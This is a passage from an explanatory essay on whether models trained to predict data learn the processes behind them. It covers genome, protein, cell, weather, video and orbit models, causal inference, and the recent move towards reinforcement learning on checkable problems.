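Some newer genome models learn from DNA alone, while others also get help such as alignments, in which researchers have already lined up matching stretches of DNA from different species. *RAGenome* (2026) compares several of these models using AUROC, the chance that a model gives a random harmful mutation a worse score than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. GPN-Star and GPN-MSA, which use alignments, scored 0.92 and 0.90, while RAGenome scored 0.87 and Evo 2 scored 0.80. But GPN-Star and GPN-MSA read only short stretches of DNA and do poorly at finding genes, a task at which Evo 2 was the best of the models compared.

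*BEND 2.0* (2026) tested how well genome models predict the effect of mutations on splicing, the step in which cells cut out introns. A simple formula fitted to the internal values of a model called NTv3 correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 74.1 per cent of clear cases, compared with 69.2 per cent for a network trained from scratch. This version of NTv3 had already been trained on laboratory measurements as well as DNA.

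AlphaGenome, Google DeepMind's model, relies even more on measurements. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (2026) describes how the model reads a million letters of DNA and predicts thousands of laboratory readings, such as how active each gene is. No human judges these data, but laboratories had to run the experiments that produced them. In September 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) released an atlas of the model's predictions for human mutations and more than 2,500 short DNA patterns that recur across the genome.

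Labels can also be used to extract what a model has learned from unlabelled data. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, used ClinVar's labels to train a classifier on Evo 2's internal values, which reached an AUROC of 0.997 on 839,000 mutations. ClinVar contains disproportionately many well-studied mutations, so this score probably overstates how well the classifier would do on an unfamiliar mutation in a patient. Still, Evo 2 appears to contain much more information about disease than its probabilities show.

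### Sleep recordings

A sleep laboratory records a patient's brain waves, eye movements, heartbeat, muscle activity and breathing all night. Technicians can use these signals to identify the stages of sleep, but not to tell who will develop dementia. In 2026, Rahul Thapa and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* on SleepFM, a model trained on 585,000 hours of such recordings from about 65,000 people.

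SleepFM was trained to match different types of signal from the same short stretch of sleep. The model turned each signal, such as the heartbeat, into a list of numbers. Training made that list resemble the combined list for the other signals from the same stretch, and differ from those of other stretches. This required no diagnoses, but the team then used medical records to train a small additional network to predict disease.

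SleepFM predicted 130 conditions from one night's recording with a concordance index of at least 0.75. This index is the chance that, of two patients, the one who falls ill first had the higher predicted risk. The figure for dementia was 0.85, but age alone predicts dementia quite well, so a comparison with a model that used age, sex, weight and ethnicity is fairer. SleepFM outperformed that model, and also a network trained directly on the recordings without the matching stage. It identified sleep stages about as well as the best specialised programs.

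Doctors therefore learned that a night's sleep contains more information about future illness than they had been using, but they learned less about what that information is. Emmanuel Mignot, one of the researchers, suggested that a mismatch between signals is a sign of trouble, for instance when the brain looks asleep but the heart looks awake.

### Weather

Weather models have the best results of any systems trained to predict measurements. In 2023, Remi Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained GraphCast on 39 years of global weather records. It learned to predict the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead, and it makes a ten-day forecast in 40 steps, using each prediction as the input for the next. It beat the leading physics-based forecast, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures. A successor, GenCast, produces many possible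 forecasts and beat the centre's comparable system on 97 per cent of 1,320 measures.

GraphCast has only 37 million parameters, and nobody gave it the equations of motion. But the European centre produces the records it trained on by running a physics-based model and correcting it with observations, which fills in values for places and altitudes where nobody took a reading. Some of the physics therefore reached GraphCast through its data, much as human knowledge reaches a language model through text.

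GraphCast has also given researchers a new way to study how far ahead weather can be predicted. Meteorologists have long put the limit at about two weeks. In 2025, Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim used GraphCast and data on the weather that followed to find small changes to the starting conditions that would have improved its forecasts. These changes reduced the error at ten days by 86 per cent, and forecasts remained useful beyond 30 days. Nobody could have made such forecasts at the time, since the corrections depend on later weather. When the researchers put the same starting conditions into another AI model, the error fell by at most 21 per cent, so many of the corrections probably compensated for faults in GraphCast. The result gives researchers reason to re-examine the two-week limit, but doesn't settle whether it is correct.

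### Larger protein models that predict worse

The main test for protein models is ProteinGym, a collection of 217 experiments covering about 2.5 million mutated proteins. In each experiment, a laboratory made many mutants of a protein and measured how well each one worked. Researchers rank the mutants by the model's scores and compare that ranking with the measured one. They use the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when the rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated.

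Several families of models do best on this test at a moderate size. The figures below for the first three families come from *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), and those for the last come from a review by the blogger arogozhnikov (2026).

| Model family | Parameters of the best versions | Parameters of larger, worse versions |
|---|---|---|
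| ESM-2 | 650 million | 3 billion and 15 billion |
| xTrimoPGLM | 3 billion | 10 billion and 100 billion |
| ProGen3 | 1 billion and 3 billion | 10 billion and 46 billion |
| ProSST | about 110 million | larger versions |

The average decline is small, with ESM-2 falling from about 0.41 at its best to 0.40 at 15 billion parameters on ProteinGym's public table. But the largest model takes more than twenty times as much computation to run, and a language model that grew this much would normally improve a good deal. A very simple method also scores nearly as well. It lines up related proteins, counts how often each amino acid occurs at each position, and treats rare ones as harmful. In Hou's tests it scored 0.36, against 0.37 for RITA, a protein model that predicts one letter at a time.

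*Fitness Landscape for Antibodies 2* also found that larger models were not systematically better at predicting properties that matter for antibody drugs. *Medium-sized protein language models perform well at transfer learning on realistic datasets* reached a similar conclusion about models given further training on labelled data.

More data has not brought steady gains either. *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson, 2025) compared 14 models of the same design, each trained on the public protein database as it stood in a different year from 2011 to 2024. Performance fell between 2018 and 2021, although the database had grown by a billion sequences. The best model scored 0.38. Adding laboratory results for a tenth of the mutants raised the score to 0.52, though some of this gain came from testing on positions that also appeared in the added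 results.

### Why prediction and usefulness come apart

Hou and colleagues attribute the decline to the score, which is the log probability of the mutant amino acid minus that of the original. Suppose a model gives the original amino acid at some position a probability of 30 per cent, a harmless substitute 20 per cent and a harmful one 0.2 per cent. With natural logarithms, the harmless mutation scores −0.4 and the harmful one −5, so they are easy to tell apart. Now suppose a much larger model has nearly memorised the protein and gives the original amino acid 99 per cent at every position. If the remaining 1 per cent is spread evenly over the other 19 amino acids, every mutation scores about −7.5, whether it is harmful or not. A very small model has the opposite problem, with all its scores close to zero.

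This pattern appeared in PTEN, a protein that helps prevent cancer. Predictions from the 150-million-parameter version of ESM-2 had a correlation of 0.55 with the measured effects of mutations on cell growth, while the versions with 8 million and 15 billion parameters were both below 0.3. Across 154 experiments, models predicted best when they gave the original amino acids an average probability of around 30 per cent.

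Uneven sampling is another cause. Biologists have sequenced far more proteins from people, mice and common laboratory bacteria than from most other species. Steinhardt and Frances Ding studied the effect on protein models in 2024. Depending on the model, the species a protein came from explained between 26 and 69 per cent of the variation in the probability the model assigned to it, after accounting for the type of protein, according to Valence Labs' *Protein language models are biased by unequal sequence sampling*. A researcher who uses such a model to improve an enzyme from a hot-spring microbe may therefore make it more like the enzymes of ordinary bacteria and less resistant to heat.

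Sequences record ancestry as well as function. Human and chimpanzee proteins share most of their amino acids because the two species had a common ancestor a few million years ago, and many of those amino acids could change without harm. A model that recognises a primate protein can lower its loss by predicting the usual primate amino acid, without learning whether that amino acid matters. In 2022, Eli Weinstein and colleagues argued that this could make a model worse at judging function as it gets better at describing the sequences that exist. Hou and colleagues reply that this cannot be the whole explanation, because the probabilities from large models often do not match how common similar sequences are.

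This dispute matters for the third premise of the argument from data, that prediction extracts structure. Family history is real structure and helps with prediction. But if the data mix history with function, a lower loss does not guarantee better knowledge of function, and more sequences of the same kind may not separate the two.

Some shortcuts have nothing to do with biology. *In-Context Learning can distort the relationship between sequence likelihoods and biological fitness* found that when a protein contains the same segment twice, models fill in a hidden letter in one by copying it from the other. They then give the sequence a high probability whether or not the protein would work well.

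### Replies to the scaling results

Too little varied data may explain some of the failures. *ProteomeLM* describes four models trained on all the proteins of an organism together. The loss fell steadily up to 112 million parameters but not beyond, and the largest model had 328 million parameters for only 160 million training proteins. The developers attribute this to a shortage of data. Larger ESM-2 models do better on viral proteins, which are rare in the databases. Hou and colleagues think this is because even the largest models have not yet become overconfident about these proteins.

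Spinner and colleagues also see no sign that the supply of useful sequences has run out. For beta-lactamase, a well-studied enzyme that makes bacteria resistant to antibiotics, the correlation rose from about 0.25 to more than 0.6 as the database grew. But training on one laboratory experiment on the enzyme gave about 0.6, which training on unlabelled sequences matched only once the database included sequences up to about 2020.

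Mutation tests may also understate the abilities of large models. Scaling has continued to improve predictions of hidden amino acids and structure. Larger ProGen3 models can generate a wider range of proteins, and arogozhnikov notes that they usually do better than smaller ones after further training on laboratory results. Alex Carlin objects that ProteinGym averages measurements as different as growth and binding, and that some binding tests give the model no information about the molecule the protein is supposed to bind.

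Other developers no longer try to store everything in the model's parameters. *Understanding protein function with a multimodal retrieval-augmented foundation model* (2025) presents PoET-2, which looks up a protein's relatives, and can also use the protein's structure, before rating a mutation. The paper reports leading results on difficult mutations. PoET-2 still learns from unlabelled sequences, but its advantage comes from choosing the right ones to compare.

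### Single cells and the simplest baselines

Models of single cells have had even more trouble. Laboratories can measure how active each of about 20,000 genes is in one cell, and have done this for tens of millions of cells. Models such as scGPT learn by predicting the hidden activity of some genes from the activity of the rest. Their developers hoped the models would predict the effects of switching a gene on or off, which could save many experiments.

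Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested this in *Nature Methods* in 2025. They used an experiment in which researchers had activated 100 genes one at a time and 124 pairs of genes together. Five models pretrained on large collections of cells and two other deep-learning models had to predict the effects of pairs they had not seen. The simplest competitor just added the effects of the two genes:

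predicted change for A and B together = change for A + change for B

None of the seven models beat this sum. By construction, the sum cannot predict any interaction between genes, which is what researchers would most want a model to find. The models also did not consistently beat simple linear methods for single genes that were not in the training data.

The comparison also showed that the kind of data matters. Pretraining on ordinary cells helped a linear model only a little, while pretraining on other experiments that altered genes helped it more. Ordinary cells show which genes tend to be active together, but two genes may be active together because a third controls both, in which case switching off one of the two does nothing to the other. A model trained only on observations of ordinary cells can't easily distinguish this from one gene controlling the other, however many cells the data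 include.

Later that year, Henry Miller and colleagues replied that common ways of scoring these tests barely distinguish a good prediction from the average effect of all the alterations. Using scores chosen to make that distinction, they found that deep-learning models beat uninformative baselines. This is a modest achievement, but it means the earlier failures were partly due to the scoring.

### One model for many sciences

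Each system above learns from one field or a few closely related kinds of data. *Building an AI Polymath* (Ho, 2026) proposes a single model for the natural sciences. Ho, an astrophysicist, founded Polymathic AI, a research collaboration of more than 40 scientists, and published the essay in *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences.

Scientific data come in too many formats to design for each one separately, but Ho argues that they fall into a few basic forms, including time series, images and volumes, and graphs. The plan is to design one method per form for turning the data into tokens. The model would also receive a description of the instrument and how it was used, so that it could learn to allow for differences that scientists now correct by hand. Ho also calls for a shared "Science Data Bank" that would start with fluid dynamics and astrophysics, then give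 priority to the fields most likely to help those already included.

The plan depends on transfer, meaning that training on one field makes a model better at another. Ho's most direct test compares a model trained on field A and then field B with one trained on field B alone, using the same computing power. If the first does better at B, it has learned something useful from A. Ho says that in small and medium-sized tests in fluid dynamics, models that first trained on simulations of biological fluids or oceans did better on aerodynamics or astrophysics. But Ho says researchers still lack a rigorous way to measure how much knowledge passes between disciplines.

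Results from biology are mixed. Brixi and colleagues report that Evo 2, which was trained only on DNA, is better than earlier models at predicting the effects of mutations in RNA that does not code for proteins. But the Evo models do less well on proteins and are near the bottom of the ProteinGym table, according to arogozhnikov, even though DNA contains everything in a protein's sequence and more. The most surprising transfer is still from cellular automata to English text, where abstract patterns helped a model learn language faster.

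Transfer between fields is probably easiest to find in fluid dynamics, because closely related equations describe blood flow, ocean currents and clouds of gas between stars. Genomes and galaxies share no such equations. A model trained on both might learn general methods that help with any data, such as detecting repeated patterns, without learning anything about genes from the galaxy data.

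## Does predicting data well mean understanding what produced them?

A model can predict data accurately without understanding what produced them. It can rely on rules of thumb that fail when conditions change, and researchers have found models that do this. Collecting more data of the same kind does not help in such cases, because the rules of thumb fit those data as well as the true law does. More varied data often help, and so do some changes to how a model learns. But passive observations cannot reveal some facts about causes, and somebody has to intervene in the system to learn them.

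### From Kepler to Newton

In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves around the sun in an ellipse, with the sun at one focus. The planet's distance from the sun is

r = a(1 − e²) / (1 + e cos θ)

where a is half the length of the ellipse, e is how stretched it is, and θ is the angle the planet has travelled since its closest approach. An astronomer who has measured a and e can trace the orbit precisely. Later that century Isaac Newton showed that the ellipses follow from a law of force:

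F = G m₁ m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The same law applies to falling apples, tides and a spacecraft that fires its engine halfway to Mars. An ellipse fitted to the spacecraft's earlier path no longer predicts where it will go once the engine starts.

Watching the same orbit for longer may never reveal the law behind it. Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, give the example of a body circling a fixed centre. The pull towards the centre might weaken with the square of the distance, as gravity does, or grow in proportion to the distance, as with a spring. In their units, both pulls equal 1 at a distance of 1. A body that starts there at the right speed follows the same circle with the same timing under either law, so no one could tell from a perfect recording of a million laps which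 law is at work.

A different experiment would distinguish the two laws. If someone holds the body still at a distance of 2 and lets go, the pull is 1/4 under the gravity-like law and 2 under the spring-like one. By time 0.4, the body is at a distance of 1.98 under the gravity-like law and 1.84 under the spring-like one. With a typical measuring error of 0.1, one release is enough to identify the right law about 75 per cent of the time. Averaging ten releases raises that to more than 98 per cent.

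Observation alone can also be enough if it covers different cases. Newton could not move a planet, but he could compare planets at different distances from the sun. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the sun as the earth is and takes 11.9 years to orbit it. This fits an inverse-square pull, under which the orbital period grows as distance to the power 1.5, since 5.2^1.5 is about 11.9. If the pull instead grew in proportion to distance, as a spring's does, every planet would take the same time to orbit.

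### A model of orbits that did not learn gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 109 million parameters to predict planets' next positions from their earlier ones, much as Kepler did. The training data was 20 billion tokens recording the positions of suns and planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. On solar systems it had not seen, the model's predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation, and it could continue an orbit accurately for a long time.

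Vafa's team then tested whether the model had learned Newton's mechanics by training it on a related task, predicting gravitational force. Someone who knows the law of gravity needs few examples to learn this. The team gave the model the true force for 1 per cent of the positions in our solar system and trained it to predict the rest, but its predictions were poor. They also trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and had a program search for a formula that matched its answers. The program found a different formula for each of five groups of solar systems. In one formula, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance. When a comparison model received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time.

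The test is harsh in one respect, because the force depends on a planet's own mass but little can be learned about that mass from orbits. A planet's mass hardly affects its orbit, just as a heavy stone falls no faster than a light one. But the model also got the effect of distance wrong, even though it had all the positions it needed to calculate distances.

Vafa and colleagues trained models on records of games of Othello, a board game, to predict the next move. The models' first choice was legal about 90 per cent of the time or more. When the team trained a model further to report the whole board, it often got some of the pieces wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. The model had originally been trained only to predict moves, and it had learned as much about the board as that required. Branwen argued that a model has to understand a text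 to remove the last fraction of its loss. The Othello result suggests that a model has to understand only the parts of a situation that affect the next prediction.

### Changing the training to recover the force

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure with orbits to how Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a separate token. The model therefore began training with no information about which intervals were neighbours. Even after 20 billion tokens, it had learned only roughly which intervals lay close together, and without accurate distances it could not compute a force that depends on distance.

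Liu and colleagues gave their model the coordinates as ordinary numbers. At first, small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. They fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the model to handle its own errors. It then predicted better than the version with tokens, but it still worked like Kepler. A linear formula could recover the dimensions of the ellipse from the model's internal values almost perfectly, but it recovered the force less well.

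The last change was to show the model only the two most recent positions instead of up to 100. The formula could then read off the force with an R² of 0.999, where 1 is perfect, compared with about 0.9 before. The reason is visible in the equation of motion. For a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line. To predict the bend in the path from two positions, the model has to work out the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. With 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse and follow the curve.

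This is a problem for the argument from data, because the model that fitted ellipses predicted more accurately. A long history averages out noise, so training for the lowest loss favoured the model that represented force less well, and the researchers had to withhold data to get a model that represented it better. They also knew from Newton that two positions would be enough and that they should look for force. Two positions were enough only because every orbit in their data had the same central mass. In Vafa's data the mass varied between solar systems, so a model would need a third position to work out how strongly the sun pulls. Liu and colleagues also did not repeat Vafa's test, so their result does not show that the model could use the force in a new task.

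Other researchers build more physics into the model. The model in Wang and Priye (2026), *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models*, is built so that friction can only remove energy. It learns from data how the energy depends on the system's state and how quickly friction drains it. Its predictions for an intervention it had not seen were 2 to 17 times better than a linear model's. But when nobody had specified how a changed quantity enters the equations, its errors were between 7 and a billion times larger than under familiar conditions.

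### Video models outside their training range

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, ran a similar test on models that generate video. They simulated a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding, and a ball falling after a sideways throw. For each situation, they trained models of 22 million to 310 million parameters from scratch on 30,000 to 3 million videos. Each model received the first three frames of a new video and generated the rest. The researchers then compared each ball's speed in the generated frames with its true speed.

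For the ball at constant speed, with speeds and sizes within the training range, the smallest model trained on the fewest videos had an average error of 0.022. The largest model trained on the most videos reached 0.012, close to the 0.010 that came from the measuring method. Outside the training range, the largest model's error was 0.427, about 36 times as high. More training data did not reliably reduce this error. A medium-sized model had an error of 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million.

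The models seemed to imitate the most similar training video. Kang and colleagues trained one model only on videos of fast balls moving left or right. When given a slow ball rolling right, it sometimes reversed the ball's direction. They trained another model on red balls and blue squares. In 1,400 tests, it always turned red squares into balls and blue balls into squares.

Models did much better with new combinations of familiar things. Kang's team made more complicated scenes, each containing a red ball and four of eight other types of object, which gives 70 combinations. When a model was trained on 6 combinations, human judges found 67 per cent of its videos of unseen combinations physically wrong. For a model trained on 60, the figure was 10 per cent. The second model also had ten times as many training videos, but both trained for the same number of steps, and Kang's team attributes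 the improvement to the greater variety of combinations.

A lack of variety in the training data may also explain part of the failure outside the training range. If a model is trained only on fast balls, the rules "a ball keeps its speed" and "balls are fast" both fit all its data, so the data provide little reason to favor the first. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, started instead with six video models already trained on other footage. They trained these further on 5,206 simulated videos of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. The training rewarded only prediction and included no equations of motion. Before this further training, none of the models could produce a normal swing in any of 60 tests.

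A pendulum takes slightly longer to complete a wide swing than a narrow one. To a good approximation its period is

T = T₀ × (1 + θ²/16)

where T₀ is the period for very small swings and θ is the greatest angle, in radians. Going from 10 to 60 degrees lengthens the period by 7.1 per cent. This effect was barely visible in the training videos, where it accounted for 0.74 per cent of the squared movement of the swing, and only 1 per cent of the two-second stretches went beyond 45 degrees. Yet after seeing two seconds of a real swing, five of the six models reproduced it. To check that the models were not just copying the rhythm, Li and colleagues replaced those two seconds with an artificial swing whose period did not depend on its width. The models still lengthened the period almost as much.

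Some of the models also extrapolated beyond the training lamps, which had effective lengths between 0.81 and 1.51 metres. For lamps of 0.70 and 1.76 metres, the best model, Wan, produced swings that corresponded to lengths within about 6 per cent of the true ones, although the nearest training lengths were 14 to 17 per cent away.

Li's team also trained two models on the lamp videos with no earlier video training. On ordinary tests, their error was about half of Wan's, and they also learned that the period lengthens. But when a scene contained three lamps, these models merged them into one in the middle, where the lamp had been in every training video. All six pretrained models kept the lamps separate. So earlier training on other footage helped with new situations, even though it did not produce the lowest error on familiar ones.

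The pretrained models had limits. Given a single picture of a lamp held at 60 degrees, only Wan made the lamp swing with roughly the right period, and only in three of four runs. Two models showed the lamp hanging motionless in the air. Li and colleagues argue that these models had learned the law but could not work out the starting state, because one picture does not show how fast something is moving. In another test, Wan learned how a block rocks on a shaking floor, but the block lost less than a third as much speed as it should have when it struck the floor. *Apple-π* (2026), a benchmark for video models, found that such models did worse when several physical laws applied in turn than when only one did, and worse on real footage than on simulations.

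### Learning to act mostly by watching

If prediction teaches a model something general, the model should be able to do things that nobody trained it to do. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025) reports such abilities in Google's Veo 3. The researchers gave the model a picture and an instruction, and it generated an eight-second video. It could outline objects, detect edges and trace a path through a maze this way. However, a language model rewrites each instruction before Veo receives it, and according to the paper, the solutions to some tasks probably came from the language model.

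V-JEPA 2, the video model that LeCun cites, provides more direct evidence because people have used it to control robots. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (*V-JEPA 2*, 2025) hid parts of videos and trained the model to predict a numerical summary of each hidden part rather than its pixels. This lets the model ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree.

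The internet videos the model learned from do not record the commands that move a robot arm. The team therefore kept the trained model fixed and added a second network, which learned from less than 62 hours of robot recordings how the summary changes after each arm movement. For each task, the system receives a picture of the goal. It predicts the results of many possible movements, chooses those whose predicted result is most like the goal, makes a movement, and then plans again. In two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data, it picked up unfamiliar objects and put them in new places.

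V-JEPA 2 was trained on a million hours of internet video, about 16,000 hours for every hour of robot recordings. It is hard to tell how much the last few hundred thousand hours contributed. When Assran and colleagues increased the collection from 2 million to 22 million videos, average accuracy on six recognition tests rose by only one percentage point. The robot tasks were also simple, and people gave the robot pictures of the goals.

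Dreamer 4, the Minecraft system, likewise needed the players' actions for only a small part of its recordings. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) then had the system practise inside its own predictions, using reinforcement learning to favour actions that led towards its goal. To collect a diamond in the real game, it had to choose more than 20,000 actions in sequence.

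This is a harder test than predicting the next frame of a recording. If the predictions had been badly wrong about what happens when a player breaks a block or makes a tool, skills learned from them would have failed in the real game. Still, Hafner and colleagues started each practice session from a recorded situation and discouraged the system from straying far from what human players do. Minecraft also has the same rules everywhere, so the result gives little evidence about places where the rules differ from those in the recordings.

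### Two causes, one set of data

Even a perfect predictor may not be able to tell what causes what. Suppose a survey of 1,000 people finds this:

| | Low mood | Normal mood |
|---|---|---|
| Poor sleep | 400 | 100 |
| Good sleep | 100 | 400 |

Perhaps poor sleep causes low mood. Half of the people sleep badly for reasons of their own, and low mood follows in 80 per cent of them, compared with 20 per cent of those who sleep well. Or perhaps low mood causes poor sleep. Then half of the people have low mood for other reasons, and 80 per cent of them sleep badly, compared with 20 per cent of the rest. Both explanations produce exactly the numbers in the table:

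0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 have both problems, and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 have only poor sleep

Models based on the two explanations have the same loss, 1.72 bits per person, so training by prediction gives no reason to choose between them, even with a billion more survey answers.

Suppose a doctor gives everyone a treatment that ensures good sleep and has no other effect. The share of people with low mood falls from 50 to 20 per cent if poor sleep causes low mood, but stays at 50 per cent if low mood causes poor sleep. Daily records of sleep and mood would help show which comes first, but stress could still disturb people's sleep first and their mood a few days later. In that case the treatment would not improve their mood either.

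### Records of other people's experiments

The best reply to this objection is that people have been intervening in the world and writing down the results for centuries, and AI training data includes those records. If a medical journal reports that a sleep treatment reduced low mood in a randomised trial, a model can learn the answer to the doctor's question by reading. Video also shows people pushing, dropping and cutting things, and the Minecraft recordings show what happened after each key press.

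But these records cover only interventions that somebody has made, and people choose when to intervene. Doctors tend to give the strongest drugs to the sickest patients, so a good drug may be associated with more deaths in hospital records. A model trained to predict those records would correctly predict a higher risk for patients on the drug, but it could also wrongly predict that stopping the drug would help them. Randomised trials avoid this problem by assigning the drug at random, but reports of such trials make up a tiny part of what people write.

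In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider a system that makes decisions in an environment and is told about each change to that environment. They prove that if its choices stay close to the best possible under a large enough range of changes, the system must have learned an approximate causal model of whatever affects its success. The closer its choices are to the best, the more accurate that model must be. The basic theorem covers decisions that do not themselves alter the relevant parts of the environment.

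The proof works by reading a system's causal knowledge from its choices. Imagine a pharmacy that should order a large stock of antidepressants only if more than 35 per cent of its customers have low mood. A share q of the customers now gets the sleep treatment. If poor sleep causes low mood, the proportion with low mood is

0.5 − 0.3 × q

and the best choice switches to a small order once q passes 0.5. If low mood causes poor sleep, the proportion stays at 0.5 and a large order is always best. An observer who sees the system switch at q = 0.5 can calculate that it expects 20 per cent of treated customers to have low mood. Repeating this for other changes and other variables gradually reveals the whole causal model.

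The theorem supports both sides of the dispute about prediction. If a language model made good decisions under a wide range of changes, critics could not say it had learned only correlations. But the theorem does not show that training by prediction produces such a system. If two causal explanations fit the training data equally well but call for different decisions after a change, the data cannot ensure that a system will make the right one.

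### What a system can learn only by acting

Some knowledge therefore requires an experiment, although a person can run it and pass on the results. Researchers often have to test a new drug to learn its side effects. They may also have to test how a material behaves at a pressure that nobody has observed, since several possible laws may agree at every other pressure but differ at that one. A robot has to move, or learn from recordings of similar robots moving, to find out what its motor commands do, and even V-JEPA 2 needed some of these recordings.

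A similar gap can arise when nobody knows how sensitive a sensor is, because a large movement recorded by an insensitive sensor may look the same as a small movement recorded by a sensitive one. Yuan and Liu point out that taking more readings cannot distinguish the two cases, but measuring one object of known size can. They prove that, under certain mathematical conditions, a learner can recover the right law from a set of candidates exactly when some available experiment distinguishes every pair of them.

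Being able to choose experiments is an advantage in itself. In the discussion of sample efficiency with Byrnes, another commenter noted that people can look for the information they lack and get feedback on their own mistakes, whereas pretraining mostly uses data that other people produced for their own purposes.

Experiments can still be expensive. Yuan and Liu calculated how many a learner needs if it knows only that a law changes gradually from one situation to the next. For a squared error of ε, the cost grows as

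1/ε^((d+4)/2)

where d is the number of quantities that describe the situation and the action. With four quantities, halving the squared error takes 16 times as many measurements, and with ten it takes 128 times as many. The result holds even for a learner that uses everything it has measured so far to choose its next experiment. Only knowing more about the form of the law beforehand, or measuring it more directly, would reduce the cost.

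## Do recent advances still come from unsupervised learning?

Recent advances come only partly from unsupervised learning. Pretraining still supplies most of what a language model knows, but since late 2024 many of the largest gains, especially in mathematics and programming, have come from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. People also do more of the teaching than "unsupervised" suggests, because developers pay experts to write many of these problems. But learning from results has also produced the clearest cases so far of systems discovering things that nobody knew.

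### The turn to reinforcement learning

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and later of Safe Superintelligence, was one of the most influential advocates of scaling. In November 2024 he told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued, as *Is deep learning actually hitting a wall?* recounts. A month later, at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, he predicted that pretraining as developers then practised it would "unquestionably end", according to the transcript in CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*. He argued that computing power keeps growing but data does not, because "we have but one internet", and he called data the fossil fuel of AI. The Decoder notes that, unlike oil, data can be copied, so the limit probably lies in the knowledge that models can extract. Sutskever still expected existing data to take AI further, according to a news report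 that Low (2024) reposted.

OpenAI had already shown an alternative in September 2024, when it released a preview of o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. DeepSeek published a similar method in January 2025. In an interview with Patel that November, Sutskever described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling that was giving way to an age of research. He had heard that developers now used more computing power for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, and said that a model learns relatively little from each long attempt.

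### One training step

Suppose the problem is to count the whole numbers below 1,000 that are divisible by 3 or 5. The training program has the model write eight separate attempts, choosing tokens at random according to its probabilities, so the attempts differ. Two reach the right answer, 466. The other six are wrong, most of them because they add the 333 multiples of 3 to the 199 multiples of 5 without subtracting the 66 numbers that are multiples of both.

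A checker compares each final answer with the stored one and gives 1 point for a match and 0 otherwise. In GRPO, the method that DeepSeek used, the program then calculates a weight for each attempt:

weight = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

Here the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt gets a weight of about 1.73 and each incorrect one about −0.58. The program adjusts the parameters to make every token in the correct attempts more likely and every token in the incorrect ones less likely.

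This is crude, because a correct attempt may include a pointless detour, and the update reinforces that too. But over thousands of problems, detours appear about as often in wrong attempts as in correct ones, so the updates for and against them largely cancel. The step of subtracting the overlap appears mostly in correct attempts, so the model learns to do it more often.

DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a pretrained model without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. The model's score on AIME 2024, a difficult American school maths competition, rose from 15.6 per cent to more than 70 per cent. People still had to write the training problems and supply the answers, though they didn't have to label the steps.

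### How developers divide their computing power

Few developers disclose how much computing each stage of training uses. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million processor-hours to train V3, the model on which its R1 reasoning model is built. It reported another 147,000, about 5 per cent as much, for the reinforcement learning and related work that turned V3 into R1. For V3.2, released at the end of 2025, the company said later-stage training used more than 10 per cent as much computing as pretraining. xAI's launch presentation for Grok 4 in July 2025 showed roughly equal amounts of computing for reinforcement learning and pretraining.

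In September 2025 Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI had probably used less computing power to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, an older and weaker model. OpenAI has not confirmed how much it used for either. Epoch AI explained that reinforcement learning then improved models more than pretraining did for the same money, so OpenAI applied a lot of it to a smaller model instead of pretraining another very large one. Epoch AI did not expect the total computing power used for training to keep falling.

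That expectation makes sense because a developer that spends 5 per cent of its training budget on reinforcement learning can increase that spending tenfold while raising the total by less than half. Once it spends as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, another tenfold increase makes the whole run more than five times as expensive. Some of the rapid progress in 2025 may therefore have come from a cheap increase in reinforcement learning that developers could make only once.

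### The experts behind the data

Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that even this progress rests mostly on data. He describes reinforcement learning as a way to make synthetic data, because the model learns to predict its own successful attempts much as it would predict a web page. This only works if the model sometimes succeeds, so developers buy examples from human specialists. Lawyers write realistic securities filings, and management consultants write market research. Other specialists write rubrics for grading answers or explain their reasoning step by step. According to Patel, the companies that organise this work earn billions of dollars a year.

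*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, gives further examples. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. The start-up Mechanize takes existing software and creates exercises in which a model has to rebuild that software.

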